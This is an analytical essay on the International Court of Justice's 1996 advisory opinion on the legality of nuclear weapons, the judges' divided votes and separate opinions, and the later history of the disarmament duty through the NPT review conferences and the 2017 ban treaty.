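The majority's refusal to look behind the Assembly's vote answered most of this, and it avoids having judges rate the quality of an Assembly majority. But the Court did not discuss whether the request was an "important question", for which the Charter requires a two-thirds majority. The vote of 78 to 43 was slightly below that.

Oda was probably right about the sponsors' motives. The Assembly had been calling the use of nuclear weapons unlawful since 1961, and the campaigners wanted a court to agree. But the nuclear-armed states had never accepted that those declarations stated the law, and this disagreement among its members gave the Assembly a reason to ask the Court. Oda's argument is better as advice to governments on when to request an opinion than as a ground for the judges to refuse one.

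### "Permitted" and "in any circumstance"

After agreeing to answer, the Court had to decide what the Assembly had asked. In English, the question was whether threatening or using nuclear weapons was "in any circumstance permitted". The French text used *en toute circonstance*, which can mean "in every circumstance".

On the English wording, a "no" means that a state may never lawfully use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, while on the French wording, as some states read it, a "no" means only that such a use or threat is sometimes unlawful, which hardly anyone denied. The Court said that it did not need to decide between the texts, because the Assembly's real objective was clearly "to determine the legality or illegality of the threat or use of nuclear weapons". This was a sensible reading of what the Assembly wanted, but it replaced a yes-or-no question with an open one, which allowed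 the Court to give an answer that was neither yes nor no.

The word "permitted" caused a deeper dispute. Several states objected that it implied nuclear weapons were unlawful unless some treaty or customary rule authorised them. They relied on the Lotus presumption, that states may do whatever no rule forbids. It comes from a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice about a collision on the high seas between the French steamer *Lotus* and a Turkish ship. France argued that Turkey needed a rule entitling it to prosecute the French officer on watch. The judges disagreed, saying that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". On this view, opponents of nuclear weapons had to find a rule prohibiting them. Other states doubted that the 1927 statement still held, or that it applied to circumstances so different from a collision at sea. There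 was also a proposal to replace "permitted" with "prohibited".

The Court took neither side. Since the nuclear-armed states before it did not contest the humanitarian rules, it concluded that the choice of word and the burden of proof were "without particular significance". That is true when the accepted rules produce an answer, but when they do not, the presumption decides the case. Under the Lotus approach a state may act if the law is silent or unclear, while under the opposite approach it may not. Because the Court set the question aside at the start, it had no default rule for extreme self-defence, the one situation in which it found that it could not decide.

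## The 1996 opinion and its missing answer on extreme self-defence

After setting aside the argument over the word "permitted", the Court had to find the rules that govern nuclear weapons and apply them. It found many rules but applied them only in part. The judges split seven to seven on the hardest point, and the President's casting vote carried the conclusion that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but that the Court could not decide whether a state fighting for its survival could lawfully use them.

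### Human rights, genocide and the environment

Some states that considered nuclear weapons unlawful relied on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids the arbitrary taking of life. The International Court of Justice accepted that the right to life applies in wartime and that governments may not suspend it even in a national emergency. But it held that the more specialised law of armed conflict determines what counts as arbitrary killing in war, so the Covenant could not settle by itself whether nuclear weapons were unlawful.

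Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group as such. Some states thought that judges could infer this intent, because anyone who uses a nuclear weapon knows what it does. The Court replied that it could find such intent only after looking at the circumstances of each case.

Other arguments drew on environmental law, including a 1977 rule against methods of warfare that cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to nature. Opponents answered that most of these rules were meant for peacetime or did not bind them. The Court thought that states could not have intended to give up self-defence when they agreed to protect the environment. But it said that a government must count environmental harm when judging whether an attack is necessary and proportionate.

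The rest of the opinion depended almost entirely on two bodies of law, the UN Charter's rules on when a state may use force and the rules on how it may fight. The Court said it had to apply both with the special nature of nuclear weapons in mind, since their destructive power "cannot be contained in either space or time".

### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against other states, and Article 51 preserves each state's right to defend itself against an armed attack. Neither article mentions particular weapons, so the Court concluded that the Charter neither prohibits nor permits nuclear ones.

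Customary law limits self-defence to what is necessary and proportionate. Some states argued that a nuclear response could never be proportionate, because it would probably escalate. The Court declined to quantify that risk and said only that governments must bear it in mind. It left open the possibility that nuclear self-defence could sometimes be proportionate. But it also held that even proportionate force must comply with humanitarian law, which applies just as strictly to a state defending itself.

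The Court held that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be, and no state in the proceedings claimed otherwise. This put the legality of nuclear deterrence in question, because deterrence works only if other governments believe that a state is willing to use its weapons. Some states argued that merely possessing them was an unlawful threat. The Court answered that this depends on whether the use the government has in mind would be aggressive, unnecessary or disproportionate. It then said that it would not rule on the policy of deterrence, although nuclear threats usually take that form.

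### No rule against nuclear weapons as such

The Court then considered whether any specific rule banned nuclear weapons. It began by saying that state practice shows weapons become illegal through prohibition, not through lack of authorisation, a remark that sits oddly with its refusal to rule on the Lotus presumption. It therefore looked for a prohibition, as the nuclear-armed states had said it should.

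The best candidates for a treaty ban on nuclear weapons were the rules against poison in a Hague Declaration of 1899, the Hague Regulations of 1907 and the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Radiation poisons people, but states had always understood these rules to cover weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate, and had not applied them to nuclear weapons. States had banned other weapons of mass destruction through treaties written for the purpose, as they did for biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

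Existing nuclear treaties restrict the acquisition, deployment and testing of the weapons. The Court saw them as "foreshadowing a future general prohibition", but not as a prohibition in themselves. Two of them create nuclear-weapon-free zones, one in Latin America and one in the South Pacific. In protocols to these two treaties, nuclear-armed states promise not to use the weapons against members. Most of those states reserved the right to reconsider in certain situations, such as an attack by a member allied with another nuclear power. The zones' members did not object.

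A customary rule needs a general practice and a belief that the law requires it (*opinio juris*). No state had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Opponents took this as evidence of a rule, while the nuclear-armed states said that the circumstances that might justify use had fortunately not arisen. Because states were "profoundly divided" over the reason for non-use, the Court could not find a shared belief that the law forbade using the weapons.

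The Court also found no specific ban on nuclear weapons in the General Assembly's resolutions. The first resolution to declare their use illegal, in 1961, passed by 55 votes to 20 with 26 abstentions, and later ones also met substantial opposition. The Court noted that in 1961 the Assembly had applied the general laws of war to nuclear weapons, when it could have cited a specific ban if one had existed. The Court therefore described an emerging belief that using nuclear weapons was prohibited, held back by the "still strong adherence" of some states to deterrence.

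Several judges disagreed with how the Court weighed this evidence. Schwebel (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel*, thought the resolutions fell far short of showing a belief in illegality. In his view, repeating them against sustained opposition was "a mark of ineffectuality in law formation". He stressed that the states relying on deterrence held most of the world's military and economic power. Judge Shi Jiuyong of China objected to that kind of reasoning, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996). He regarded deterrence as a policy with no legal value, and thought giving extra weight to a few powerful countries went against the formal equality of states.

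Schwebel has the better case on whether a ban existed, because it is hard to infer a universal custom that nuclear-armed states have openly rejected for decades. Shi's objection has more force against the Court's later return to deterrence as a reason to doubt that a nuclear attack would always be unlawful.

### Humanitarian law and weapons not yet invented

Without a specific ban, the Court's answer depended on general humanitarian law, in which it identified two cardinal principles. States must never make civilians the object of attack, and so must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. They must also not cause combatants unnecessary suffering, meaning more harm than is unavoidable in achieving a legitimate military aim. The Court called the fundamental rules of this law "intransgressible principles of international customary law", which bind states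 whether or not they have ratified the treaties that contain them.

Some doubt remained about whether these rules covered nuclear weapons. States had developed most of the rules before 1945, and the conferences that revised them in 1949 and 1974–1977 had left nuclear weapons aside. In paragraph 86 the Court held that the rules apply despite their age, because their humanitarian character extends them to all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had each told the Court that the law of armed conflict governs nuclear weapons.

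This part of the opinion has the broadest agreement behind it. Schwebel, who defended the legality of some nuclear threats, wrote that exempting later inventions would "vitiate international humanitarian law". Judge Gilbert Guillaume of France had doubts about applying the traditional rules, above all to threats, but deferred to the consensus among the states. The passage also applies to other weapons, so a government cannot escape the rules by arguing that nobody had thought of its weapon when states made them.

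The passage requires somebody to test each weapon, or each use of it, against the principles, but does not itself ban anything. The United Kingdom said that a small nuclear weapon fired at warships on the high seas, or at troops in a sparsely populated area, might kill comparatively few civilians. Other states answered that the blast, heat and radiation would always be indiscriminate, because nobody can confine them to a military target. The argument also covered neutral countries, since fallout can cross their borders, and the Court confirmed that the law of neutrality applies whatever the weapon.

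### Four paragraphs without a decision

In paragraphs 94 to 97 the Court explained why it would not choose between these views. The states that defended limited use had not specified the precise circumstances that would justify it, and they had not shown that a small nuclear strike would not escalate into an all-out exchange. The Court therefore had no sufficient basis for accepting that such use could be lawful.

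The Court then said that the use of nuclear weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but that it did not have a sufficient basis to conclude with certainty that every use would break that law.

Up to this point, the Court's difficulty had been a lack of facts and arguments. In paragraph 96 it also considered every state's right to survival, and thus to self-defence when its survival is at stake, the long practice of deterrence, and the reservations that nuclear-armed states had attached to their promises not to use the weapons. From all this it concluded in paragraph 97 that it could not say definitively whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence.

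The Court did not explain how a right to survive bears on rules about sparing civilians. Judge Rosalyn Higgins of the United Kingdom made a broader complaint in her dissent, writing that the Court had stated the requirements of humanitarian law and moved straight to a conclusion without applying them systematically (International Court of Justice, 1996).

In her dissent, she read the rule on unnecessary suffering as a balance between military need and the harm to soldiers, rather than a ban on weapons that cause terrible injuries. On civilians, she thought the Court should have asked whether a state may attack a military target when it knows that civilians nearby will die, how many deaths would be excessive, and whether a given nuclear weapon can hit only a military objective. *A non liquet on nuclear weapons* (2010), an article in a Red Cross review, likewise criticises the Court for avoiding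 the application of general humanitarian principles, and calls the result "somewhat disappointing if not entirely unexpected". This criticism is fair even if the Court was right to stop short of a total ban, because working through a few cases would have shown where the uncertainty lay.

### The six conclusions

The operative paragraph has six conclusions in reply to the Assembly's question. Only fourteen judges sat, so a tie was possible.

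| | Conclusion | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | Neither customary nor treaty law specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| B | Neither customary nor treaty law contains a comprehensive and universal ban on it as such | 11–3 |
| C | A nuclear threat or use of force that violates Article 2(4) of the Charter and does not meet all the requirements of Article 51 is unlawful | Unanimous |
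| D | Any threat or use should also be compatible with the law of armed conflict, particularly humanitarian law, and with treaties on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| E | Threat or use would generally be unlawful, but the Court cannot decide about extreme self-defence | 7–7, President's casting vote |
| F | States must pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament | Unanimous |

Conclusion F, on eliminating nuclear weapons, went beyond the question, which was about using them. Under A, international law does not specifically authorise their use, and under B it does not comprehensively prohibit it, so together the two leave the question largely open. C and D confirm that the ordinary rules apply. E is the only conclusion in which the Court told governments how those rules apply to nuclear weapons.

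Paragraph 2E has two sentences. In the first, the general finding, the Court concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons "would generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, and in particular to humanitarian law. In the second, the survival clause, the Court stated that, given the law as it stood and the facts before it, it "cannot conclude definitively" whether a state may lawfully use these weapons, or threaten to, in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when "the very survival of a State" is at stake.

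The word "generally" in conclusion E is hard to interpret. Higgins asked whether it meant most uses, most types of nuclear weapon, or all uses apart from some unnamed exceptions, and found that the conclusion left these questions open.

### Seven votes against, for opposite reasons

President Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria and Judges Ranjeva, Herczegh, Shi, Fleischhauer, Vereshchetin and Ferrari Bravo voted for paragraph E. Bedjaoui rarely wrote individual opinions, but he attached a declaration to this advisory opinion (International Court of Justice, 1996), explaining that using his casting vote was exceptional enough to justify one. He also noted that the split was not geographical. The judges from China and Russia voted with him, while those from the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Guyana, Sri Lanka and Sierra Leone voted against.

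The seven judges who opposed E wanted very different things:

| Judge | Objection to E | View of the general finding |
|---|---|---|
| Schwebel (United States) | The Court should have accepted that nuclear threat or use is sometimes lawful | Imprecise but "not unreasonable" |
| Guillaume (France) | No rule can take away a state's last means of survival | Mass-destruction weapons lawful only in extreme cases |
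| Higgins (United Kingdom) | The Court did not show its reasoning, and should not have left the question open | Not legally meaningful |
| Oda (Japan) | The Court should have declined the whole request | Part of an evasive answer |
| Shahabuddeen (Guyana) | The Court had what it needed for a definite answer | Agreed, apart from "generally" |
| Weeramantry (Sri Lanka) | Use is illegal in every circumstance | Did not go far enough |
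| Koroma (Sierra Leone) | Use is illegal in every circumstance, and the law has no gap | Agreed, apart from "generally" |

*Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* calls the narrowness of the majority misleading, since three of the six dissenting judges refused their support because the Court had not found a categorical ban. Seven judges voted against E, but Guillaume labelled his text a separate opinion, so he is not counted among the dissenters. The three judges, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, also cast the only votes against B.

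If the judges had voted on the two sentences of E separately, the general finding would probably have passed comfortably. Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, who opposed all nuclear use, would have joined the seven who supported E, making the vote ten to four. Schwebel and Guillaume could have accepted it too, for a possible twelve to two. This assumes that the three opponents of all nuclear use would have accepted the word "generally". Shahabuddeen expressed a reservation about it in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, and the objection is serious because any exceptions would depend on that word. If all three had insisted on deleting it, they might have lost votes from judges on the other side.

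Carl-August Fleischhauer of Germany is the judge most likely to have voted differently. He supported E because the Court had not stopped at the general finding. He thought humanitarian law and self-defence were of equal rank, and that stopping there would have put humanitarian law first. Without the survival clause he might have voted against E altogether, which would reduce the estimate to nine votes.

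The survival clause would have done much worse. None of the seven opponents of E supported it, so at best it would have tied and needed the casting vote again, and it would have failed if any one of its seven supporters had changed sides. Those supporters were not enthusiastic. Raymond Ranjeva of Madagascar hoped that no court would ever again have to decide along those lines, and Fleischhauer thought that the Court could and should have recognised a narrow right to use the weapons. *Declaration of Judge Ferrari Bravo* (1996) describes crucial passages of the opinion as lacking in courage and sometimes hard to read.

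So most of the judges probably supported the general finding, while the survival clause entered the opinion because it was in the same paragraph. The vote was also risky for the judges who wanted a total ban. If Bedjaoui had used his casting vote the other way, the Court would have said that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons, but not whether their use would normally violate it.

### Whether a court may leave the question open

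Lawyers call a finding that the law gives no answer a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear". Schwebel and Higgins disagreed about much else, but both thought the Court should not have made one.

Schwebel called the survival clause "an astounding conclusion". He argued that although the Charter regulates force in comprehensive terms, the Court had found that the law provided no answer to the most serious question about force. He cited the British jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, who argued in 1933 that a state cannot both claim self-defence as a legal right and place it beyond legal assessment. He also relied on the drafting history of the Court's Statute. In 1920 the committee preparing the Statute of the earlier world court added "general principles of law" to the sources that judges could use, so that they would not be left without an applicable rule. Schwebel thought that if the Court could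 say no more than this, it should have declined to give an opinion.

Higgins argued that legal rules often conflict, as the ban on using force does with the right to self-defence, and that a judge must decide which rule prevails in the circumstances and give reasons. In the later paragraphs of her dissent (International Court of Justice, 1996), she conceded that the Court had sometimes declined to answer, but for reasons of judicial propriety or defects in procedure, never because the law was deficient. She also found the Court inconsistent, because it had dismissed objections about scenarios and lawmaking when it agreed to answer, but then gave uncertain law and insufficient facts as its reasons for not finishing the answer.

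In a declaration appended to the opinion, Judge Vladlen Vereshchetin of Russia defended the clause on extreme self-defence (International Court of Justice, 1996). He argued that judges must resolve the dispute in a lawsuit, but in advisory proceedings they should state the law as they find it and report any gap rather than fill it "by way of judicial legislation". He thought nobody could fairly call the Court evasive when the law itself was inconclusive. Bedjaoui similarly argued that the Court had at least pointed out the law's imperfections and invited states to correct them.

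Vereshchetin's distinction between lawsuits and advisory opinions is sound. A court that refuses to decide a lawsuit leaves one side without a remedy, whereas a General Assembly that learns of a gap in the law can ask states to negotiate a treaty. The Court had also allowed for a gap at the start, when it described its task as ascertaining "the existence or otherwise" of applicable rules. But Vereshchetin's defence of the Court assumes that there was a gap. Higgins and Schwebel thought that the law of self-defence and humanitarian law were both well developed, and Koroma thought that the law was precise enough for a total ban. They disagreed about what the law was, but none of them thought it was missing. The Court never applied the rules case by case, so it had not shown that they left the question unanswered. Vereshchetin's defence also covers only uncertainty about the law, while the Court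 had cited uncertainty about the facts as well.

### Whether silence leaves states free

Guillaume reasoned that if the law provides no guidance in extreme circumstances, states remain free to act as they think fit. He concluded that the Court had implicitly recognised a right to use nuclear weapons when a state's survival is at stake, and with it the legality of deterrence.

Bedjaoui rejected this. He wrote that the Court's inability to go further should not "in any way be interpreted as leaving the way open" to recognising nuclear weapons as lawful. The Court had only recorded a legal uncertainty.

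Guillaume's reading depends on the Lotus presumption, which the Court had set aside as making no difference. It also takes "cannot conclude definitively" to mean that no rule exists, but the Court might equally have meant that it lacked the information to apply one. The survival clause directly follows a finding that nuclear use is generally unlawful, and a government relying on an exception to a general rule would normally have to show that the exception exists. Still, Koroma worried that the clause would in practice let the states that might use nuclear weapons judge for themselves whether that use was legal.

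### Whether survival can override humanitarian law

Higgins was most troubled by the survival clause. If a nuclear strike in self-defence complied with both the Charter and humanitarian law, it would be lawful, and the Court would have no reason for doubt. So the clause must concern a strike that violates humanitarian law, and the Court was saying that even this might be lawful if a state's survival were at stake. The nuclear-armed states had not claimed this, and had accepted that any lawful use would have to comply with both sets of rules.

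That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion. The judges agreed unanimously in D that any use should be compatible with humanitarian law. They had called its fundamental rules intransgressible and said that a proportionate act of self-defence must also comply with them. Near the end, the Court said that each of its grounds should be read in the light of the others. Bedjaoui, whose vote carried E, wrote that even extreme self-defence cannot free a state from those rules, and that it would be rash to rank the survival of a state above that of humanity. Ranjeva wrote that the law of armed conflict applies equally to victim and aggressor.

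The alternative is that the Court did not know whether any nuclear strike could comply, as it said in paragraph 95. But this does not explain why the clause is limited to survival, since a small weapon used at sea would raise the same doubt in a less desperate war. Neither reading accounts for the whole text, most likely because the seven judges who voted for the clause did not agree on what it meant. Fleischhauer did think survival could sometimes prevail. He would have allowed a state to use nuclear weapons as a last resort against an attack with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or some other deadly threat to its existence, if its response was proportionate.

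Higgins's dissent also takes survival into account more carefully. Humanitarian law already weighs military advantage against civilian harm, so a state's survival can count within that balance without suspending it. She thought only a state's survival, or preventing vast suffering among its own population, could justify the civilian deaths from a nuclear strike. Even then, the target would have to be a legitimate military one that could not be destroyed any other way. Deliberate attacks on civilians would remain illegal however desperate the state was.

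Schwebel's examples lead to a similar result. He thought a state might lawfully use a nuclear depth charge against a submarine about to launch nuclear missiles, since the blast would kill few if any civilians and might prevent an enormous number of deaths. In his view, a nuclear attack on an army in the desert might or might not be lawful, but one that destroyed cities and killed millions never could be. These examples answer part of the question the Court had called unanswerable, although they depend on the assumption that a single nuclear explosion would not lead to more.

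Schwebel's best-known example is a threat that the American secretary of state, James Baker, made in January 1991, shortly before the Gulf War. Baker warned Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, of severe retaliation if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. He later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that this could include nuclear weapons, although President Bush had decided against using them. Iraq never used its chemical or biological weapons in the war, and Aziz later said that Iraq had understood the warning as a nuclear one. Schwebel considered the threat "eminently lawful".

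Aziz's account is weaker evidence about the law than it looks. Rolf Ekeus, the UN inspector who heard it from him, warned that Iraq might be offering it as an excuse for losing, and called the matter an open question. Even a threat that worked could be unlawful, because the Court had held that a threat is lawful only if carrying it out would be. Schwebel did not specify what nuclear strike on Iraq would have met that test. He did argue that a proportionate nuclear reprisal could be lawful after an Iraqi chemical attack, but the Court had declined to rule on reprisals during war, except to say that proportionality would limit them.

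The Gulf War also illustrates a difference in the Court's wording. American survival was not in danger in 1991, though Iraq had annexed Kuwait. Paragraph 97 refers to a state using nuclear weapons when "its very survival" is at stake, which would exclude a state acting for an ally. Conclusion E refers to the survival of "a State", which could include the ally's survival. Fleischhauer read the exception as covering collective self-defence. The difference matters greatly to countries that rely on another state's nuclear weapons for protection, but the Court did not explain it.

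## What followed from the 1996 duty to negotiate disarmament

In conclusion F of the 1996 opinion, all fourteen judges of the International Court of Justice agreed that states must negotiate in good faith on every aspect of nuclear disarmament and "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations, although they could not agree on whether a state fighting for its survival may use nuclear weapons. The General Assembly had asked only about the threat or use of the weapons, but it has repeated conclusion F in its resolutions ever since.

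The Court explained the addition in paragraph 98. It expected international law and the stability of relations between states to suffer as long as governments disagreed about whether such deadly weapons were legal. The "long-promised" complete disarmament seemed to the Court the best way to end the disagreement, so it treated disarmament as a further aspect of the question, "seen in a broader context".

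Vice-President Schwebel voted for F but wrote that it could only be a dictum because it did not answer the question. His objection has some merit, because the states in the proceedings had prepared arguments about using nuclear weapons, and few had reason to argue in detail about what Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires.

### From pursuing negotiations to concluding them

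Under Article VI, each party to the NPT "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race at an early date and to achieve nuclear disarmament. The parties also undertake to negotiate a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would cover conventional forces too. On its face, Article VI creates what lawyers call an obligation of conduct, which a state meets by making a proper effort, rather than an obligation of result, which it meets only by achieving the outcome.

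In paragraph 99 the International Court of Justice (1996) said that Article VI goes beyond "a mere obligation of conduct". States had to achieve "a precise result", nuclear disarmament, and had to do so by negotiating in good faith. The Court did not explain how it got from the treaty's verb "pursue" to a duty to conclude. It gave supporting material in the next four paragraphs:

- The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons, and the Assembly had called for nuclear disarmament many times since.
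- States must perform every treaty in good faith, under the UN Charter and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.
- In April 1995 the Security Council urged all states to pursue the negotiations described in Article VI, and a month later the NPT's parties reaffirmed the importance of doing so.

All this shows that states had long wanted disarmament and had promised to negotiate in good faith, but not that they had promised to succeed. The Permanent Court of International Justice had said in 1931 that an obligation to negotiate does not imply an obligation to reach agreement, and the 1996 opinion does not address that statement.

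The bargain behind the NPT is a better argument for the Court's reading. Most parties promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in 1995 they agreed to make that promise permanent. If the five states that the treaty allows to have these weapons could satisfy Article VI by talking indefinitely, the others would have received very little in return.

The Court also loosened the link between nuclear and general disarmament. In Article VI, the words "under strict and effective international control" describe the treaty on general and complete disarmament. Conclusion F applies them to nuclear disarmament and does not mention general disarmament. A government that accepts F therefore cannot easily argue that it may keep its nuclear weapons until every state has given up its conventional forces.

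Even so, a duty to reach a result is hard to apply to any one state, because no government can conclude a treaty alone and each can blame the others for failure. A state that refuses to negotiate breaks Article VI whether the article requires a result or only negotiation. The Court's reading matters more for a state that attends talks for decades, because attendance is no longer a complete defence.

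### Whether the duty binds states outside the NPT

Conclusion F does not name the states that owe the duty. In November 1996, a speaker in the Irish parliament described it as an obligation on "nuclear weapons states" (Oireachtas, 1996). The Court described the duty more broadly in paragraph 100, saying that it "formally concerns" all 182 states then party to the NPT.

The Court added that virtually the whole international community appeared to have been involved when the General Assembly unanimously adopted resolutions on nuclear disarmament, and that disarmament needed every state's cooperation. Judge Weeramantry, in his dissenting opinion, took the Court's opinion as a reminder to "all nations". President Bedjaoui wrote in his declaration that one could go beyond the Court's conclusion and recognise a customary duty, which would also bind states outside the NPT. His wording suggests that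 the Court had not recognised such a duty itself.

Schwebel thought that F stated the obvious if it covered only the NPT's parties, and was doubtful law if it covered anyone else, because no state had argued for that in the proceedings. He was right that the Court had not shown that a customary rule existed. Unanimous resolutions can be evidence of one, but the Court did not examine what states outside the treaty believed or did. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so whether the duty binds states outside the treaty matters for four of the nine nuclear-armed states. The Marshall Islands sued India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom for failing to negotiate, but in October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases because it found that no dispute had existed when they were filed.

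### The General Assembly's yearly resolution

In *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (December 1996), the UN General Assembly took note of the opinion and underlined its unanimous conclusion on disarmament. The Assembly also called on all states to begin negotiations in 1997 on a convention to prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons. Those negotiations did not begin, and the Assembly has adopted a follow-up resolution every year since.

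| Year | What the General Assembly voted on | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | The first resolution on the opinion | 115 | 22 | 32 |
| 2002 | Only the paragraph containing the Court's conclusion | 161 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | The whole follow-up resolution | 135 | 35 | 15 |

The 2002 figures come from Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a fact sheet by a disarmament campaign, and the 2024 figures come from the UN General Assembly's *Follow-up to the advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2024). The vote on the single paragraph suggests that most governments that dislike the resolution still accept its central sentence. They are more likely to object to the demand that follows from it for early negotiations on a convention.

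The votes of 161 states are strong evidence of what most parties think Article VI requires, but they cannot by themselves commit a nuclear-armed state that disagrees. A later agreement among a treaty's parties can settle what the treaty means only if it includes the parties that would carry most of the burden. Reaching Critical Will therefore goes too far in concluding that F is now "the authoritative interpretation" of Article VI.

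Between 1996 and 2024, support for the resolution as a whole grew by 20 votes and opposition by 13, while abstentions fell by more than half. Resolutions that ask for less win more support. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, drafted a disarmament text that the Assembly adopted in December 2026 by 148 votes to 6, with 23 abstentions (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026).

### The NPT review conferences

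The NPT's parties usually meet every five years to review the treaty, and adopt a final document only if nobody objects. In 2000 the five recognised nuclear-weapon states joined a consensus that included their "unequivocal undertaking" to "accomplish the total elimination of their arsenals". Like the Court's reading of Article VI, the undertaking covers a result and not just an effort to reach it.

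Reaching Critical Will sees the Court's conclusion reflected in this undertaking. The two are close in substance, but there was also other pressure for such an undertaking. In 1995 the nuclear-weapon states had promised "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals, as part of the bargain that made the NPT permanent. In 1998 eight governments, including Ireland, Mexico and South Africa, formed the New Agenda Coalition to demand a clear commitment to eliminate the weapons. The opinion strengthened the coalition's case, but the coalition still had to win the commitment in negotiations.

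The parties last agreed on a final document in 2010. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* gives a different cause for each failure since then. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. In May 2026 the United States insisted on language faulting Iran, which Iran rejected.

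The 2026 failure did not stem only from that quarrel. *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026), a Jiji Press report, blames differing views over nuclear disarmament. The drafts show what those differences did to the text. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, the last version still mentioned the obligations in Article VI, but it no longer contained several stronger passages from the initial draft:

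- the urgency of nuclear disarmament;
- the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely;
- criticism of states that were modernising and expanding their arsenals;
- a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons.

If Iran and the United States had settled their differences, the conference would therefore have produced a document that mentioned the duty but included little to fulfil it. The parties plan to hold the next review conference in 2031.

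### From the opinion to the 2017 ban treaty

The other line of development began outside the NPT conferences, with governments and organisations concerned with what nuclear explosions do to people. In April 2010 Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, referred to the 1996 opinion in saying that his organisation found it difficult to see how any use of nuclear weapons could comply with international humanitarian law. Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted conferences on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014.

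The opinion helped this humanitarian initiative partly because the Court had found, in conclusion B, that no comprehensive and universal ban existed. Austria pledged at the end of the 2014 Vienna conference to work to "fill the legal gap", and more than 100 states later supported the pledge. Had the Court found a complete ban in 1996, these governments would have had less reason to negotiate one. Conclusion F gave them a second argument, because the duty to negotiate fell on every party to the NPT, so states without nuclear weapons could start without waiting for the others.

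In August 2016 a UN working group recommended negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons, and the General Assembly's First Committee voted for negotiations on 27 October. *UN votes to negotiate nuclear weapons ban* (2026), a participant's account from International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), describes campaigners in New York dividing countries into groups and sharing out the lobbying. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which came into force in January 2021. Its parties may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let anyone deploy them on their territory (United Nations, *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*).

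The TPNW's preamble repeats conclusion F almost word for word, without mentioning the Court, when it reaffirms the duty to "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament. The drafters also adapted conclusion E, writing that "any use" of nuclear weapons would violate the law of armed conflict. They left out the word "generally" and the doubt about extreme self-defence, so the treaty's supporters have answered for themselves the question on which the judges split.

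The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. The treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 signatories and 46 observers attended, according to *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. No NATO member came even as an observer, according to Jiji Press's Japanese report *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*. In their declaration, the parties rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on all other states to join the treaty, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also called an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons imperative, warned about artificial intelligence in nuclear command and early-warning systems, and asked the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control.

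The parties agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had influenced a new British inquiry into nuclear test veterans and France's decision to widen compensation for test victims. Her claim is plausible, since both governments announced these steps within about two weeks of the conference. But the steps address damage from past tests and do not affect present arsenals.

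### How the nuclear-armed states responded

In a joint statement in January 2022, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states reaffirmed their duty under Article VI by quoting the treaty, not the Court's version, which includes a duty to bring negotiations to a conclusion. In 2007 Christopher Ford, then a senior American non-proliferation official, had set out the legal case for the narrower reading, arguing that the treaty's words require only a good-faith effort and that its negotiators had rejected proposals for more specific disarmament duties. The second point is serious, because the Court did not discuss the negotiating history.

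An opinion article in InDepthNews quotes a blunter American statement from the close of the 2026 review conference: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". This is a weak legal argument, since Article VI is part of the treaty whatever the treaty is called. The statement is better evidence of how little weight the US government gave to the commitment it had joined in 2000.

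The United Kingdom has used the opinion to support its nuclear policy. In a 2006 white paper on replacing its nuclear submarines, the government noted that the Court had rejected the argument that using nuclear weapons would necessarily be unlawful. British judges also limited the opinion's effect at home. In 1999 a Scottish sheriff directed a jury to acquit three women who had damaged a floating laboratory that served the submarines, accepting their argument based on international law. Scotland's High Court ruled in 2001 that the sheriff had been wrong and that deploying the UK's nuclear weapons in peacetime was not an unlawful threat.

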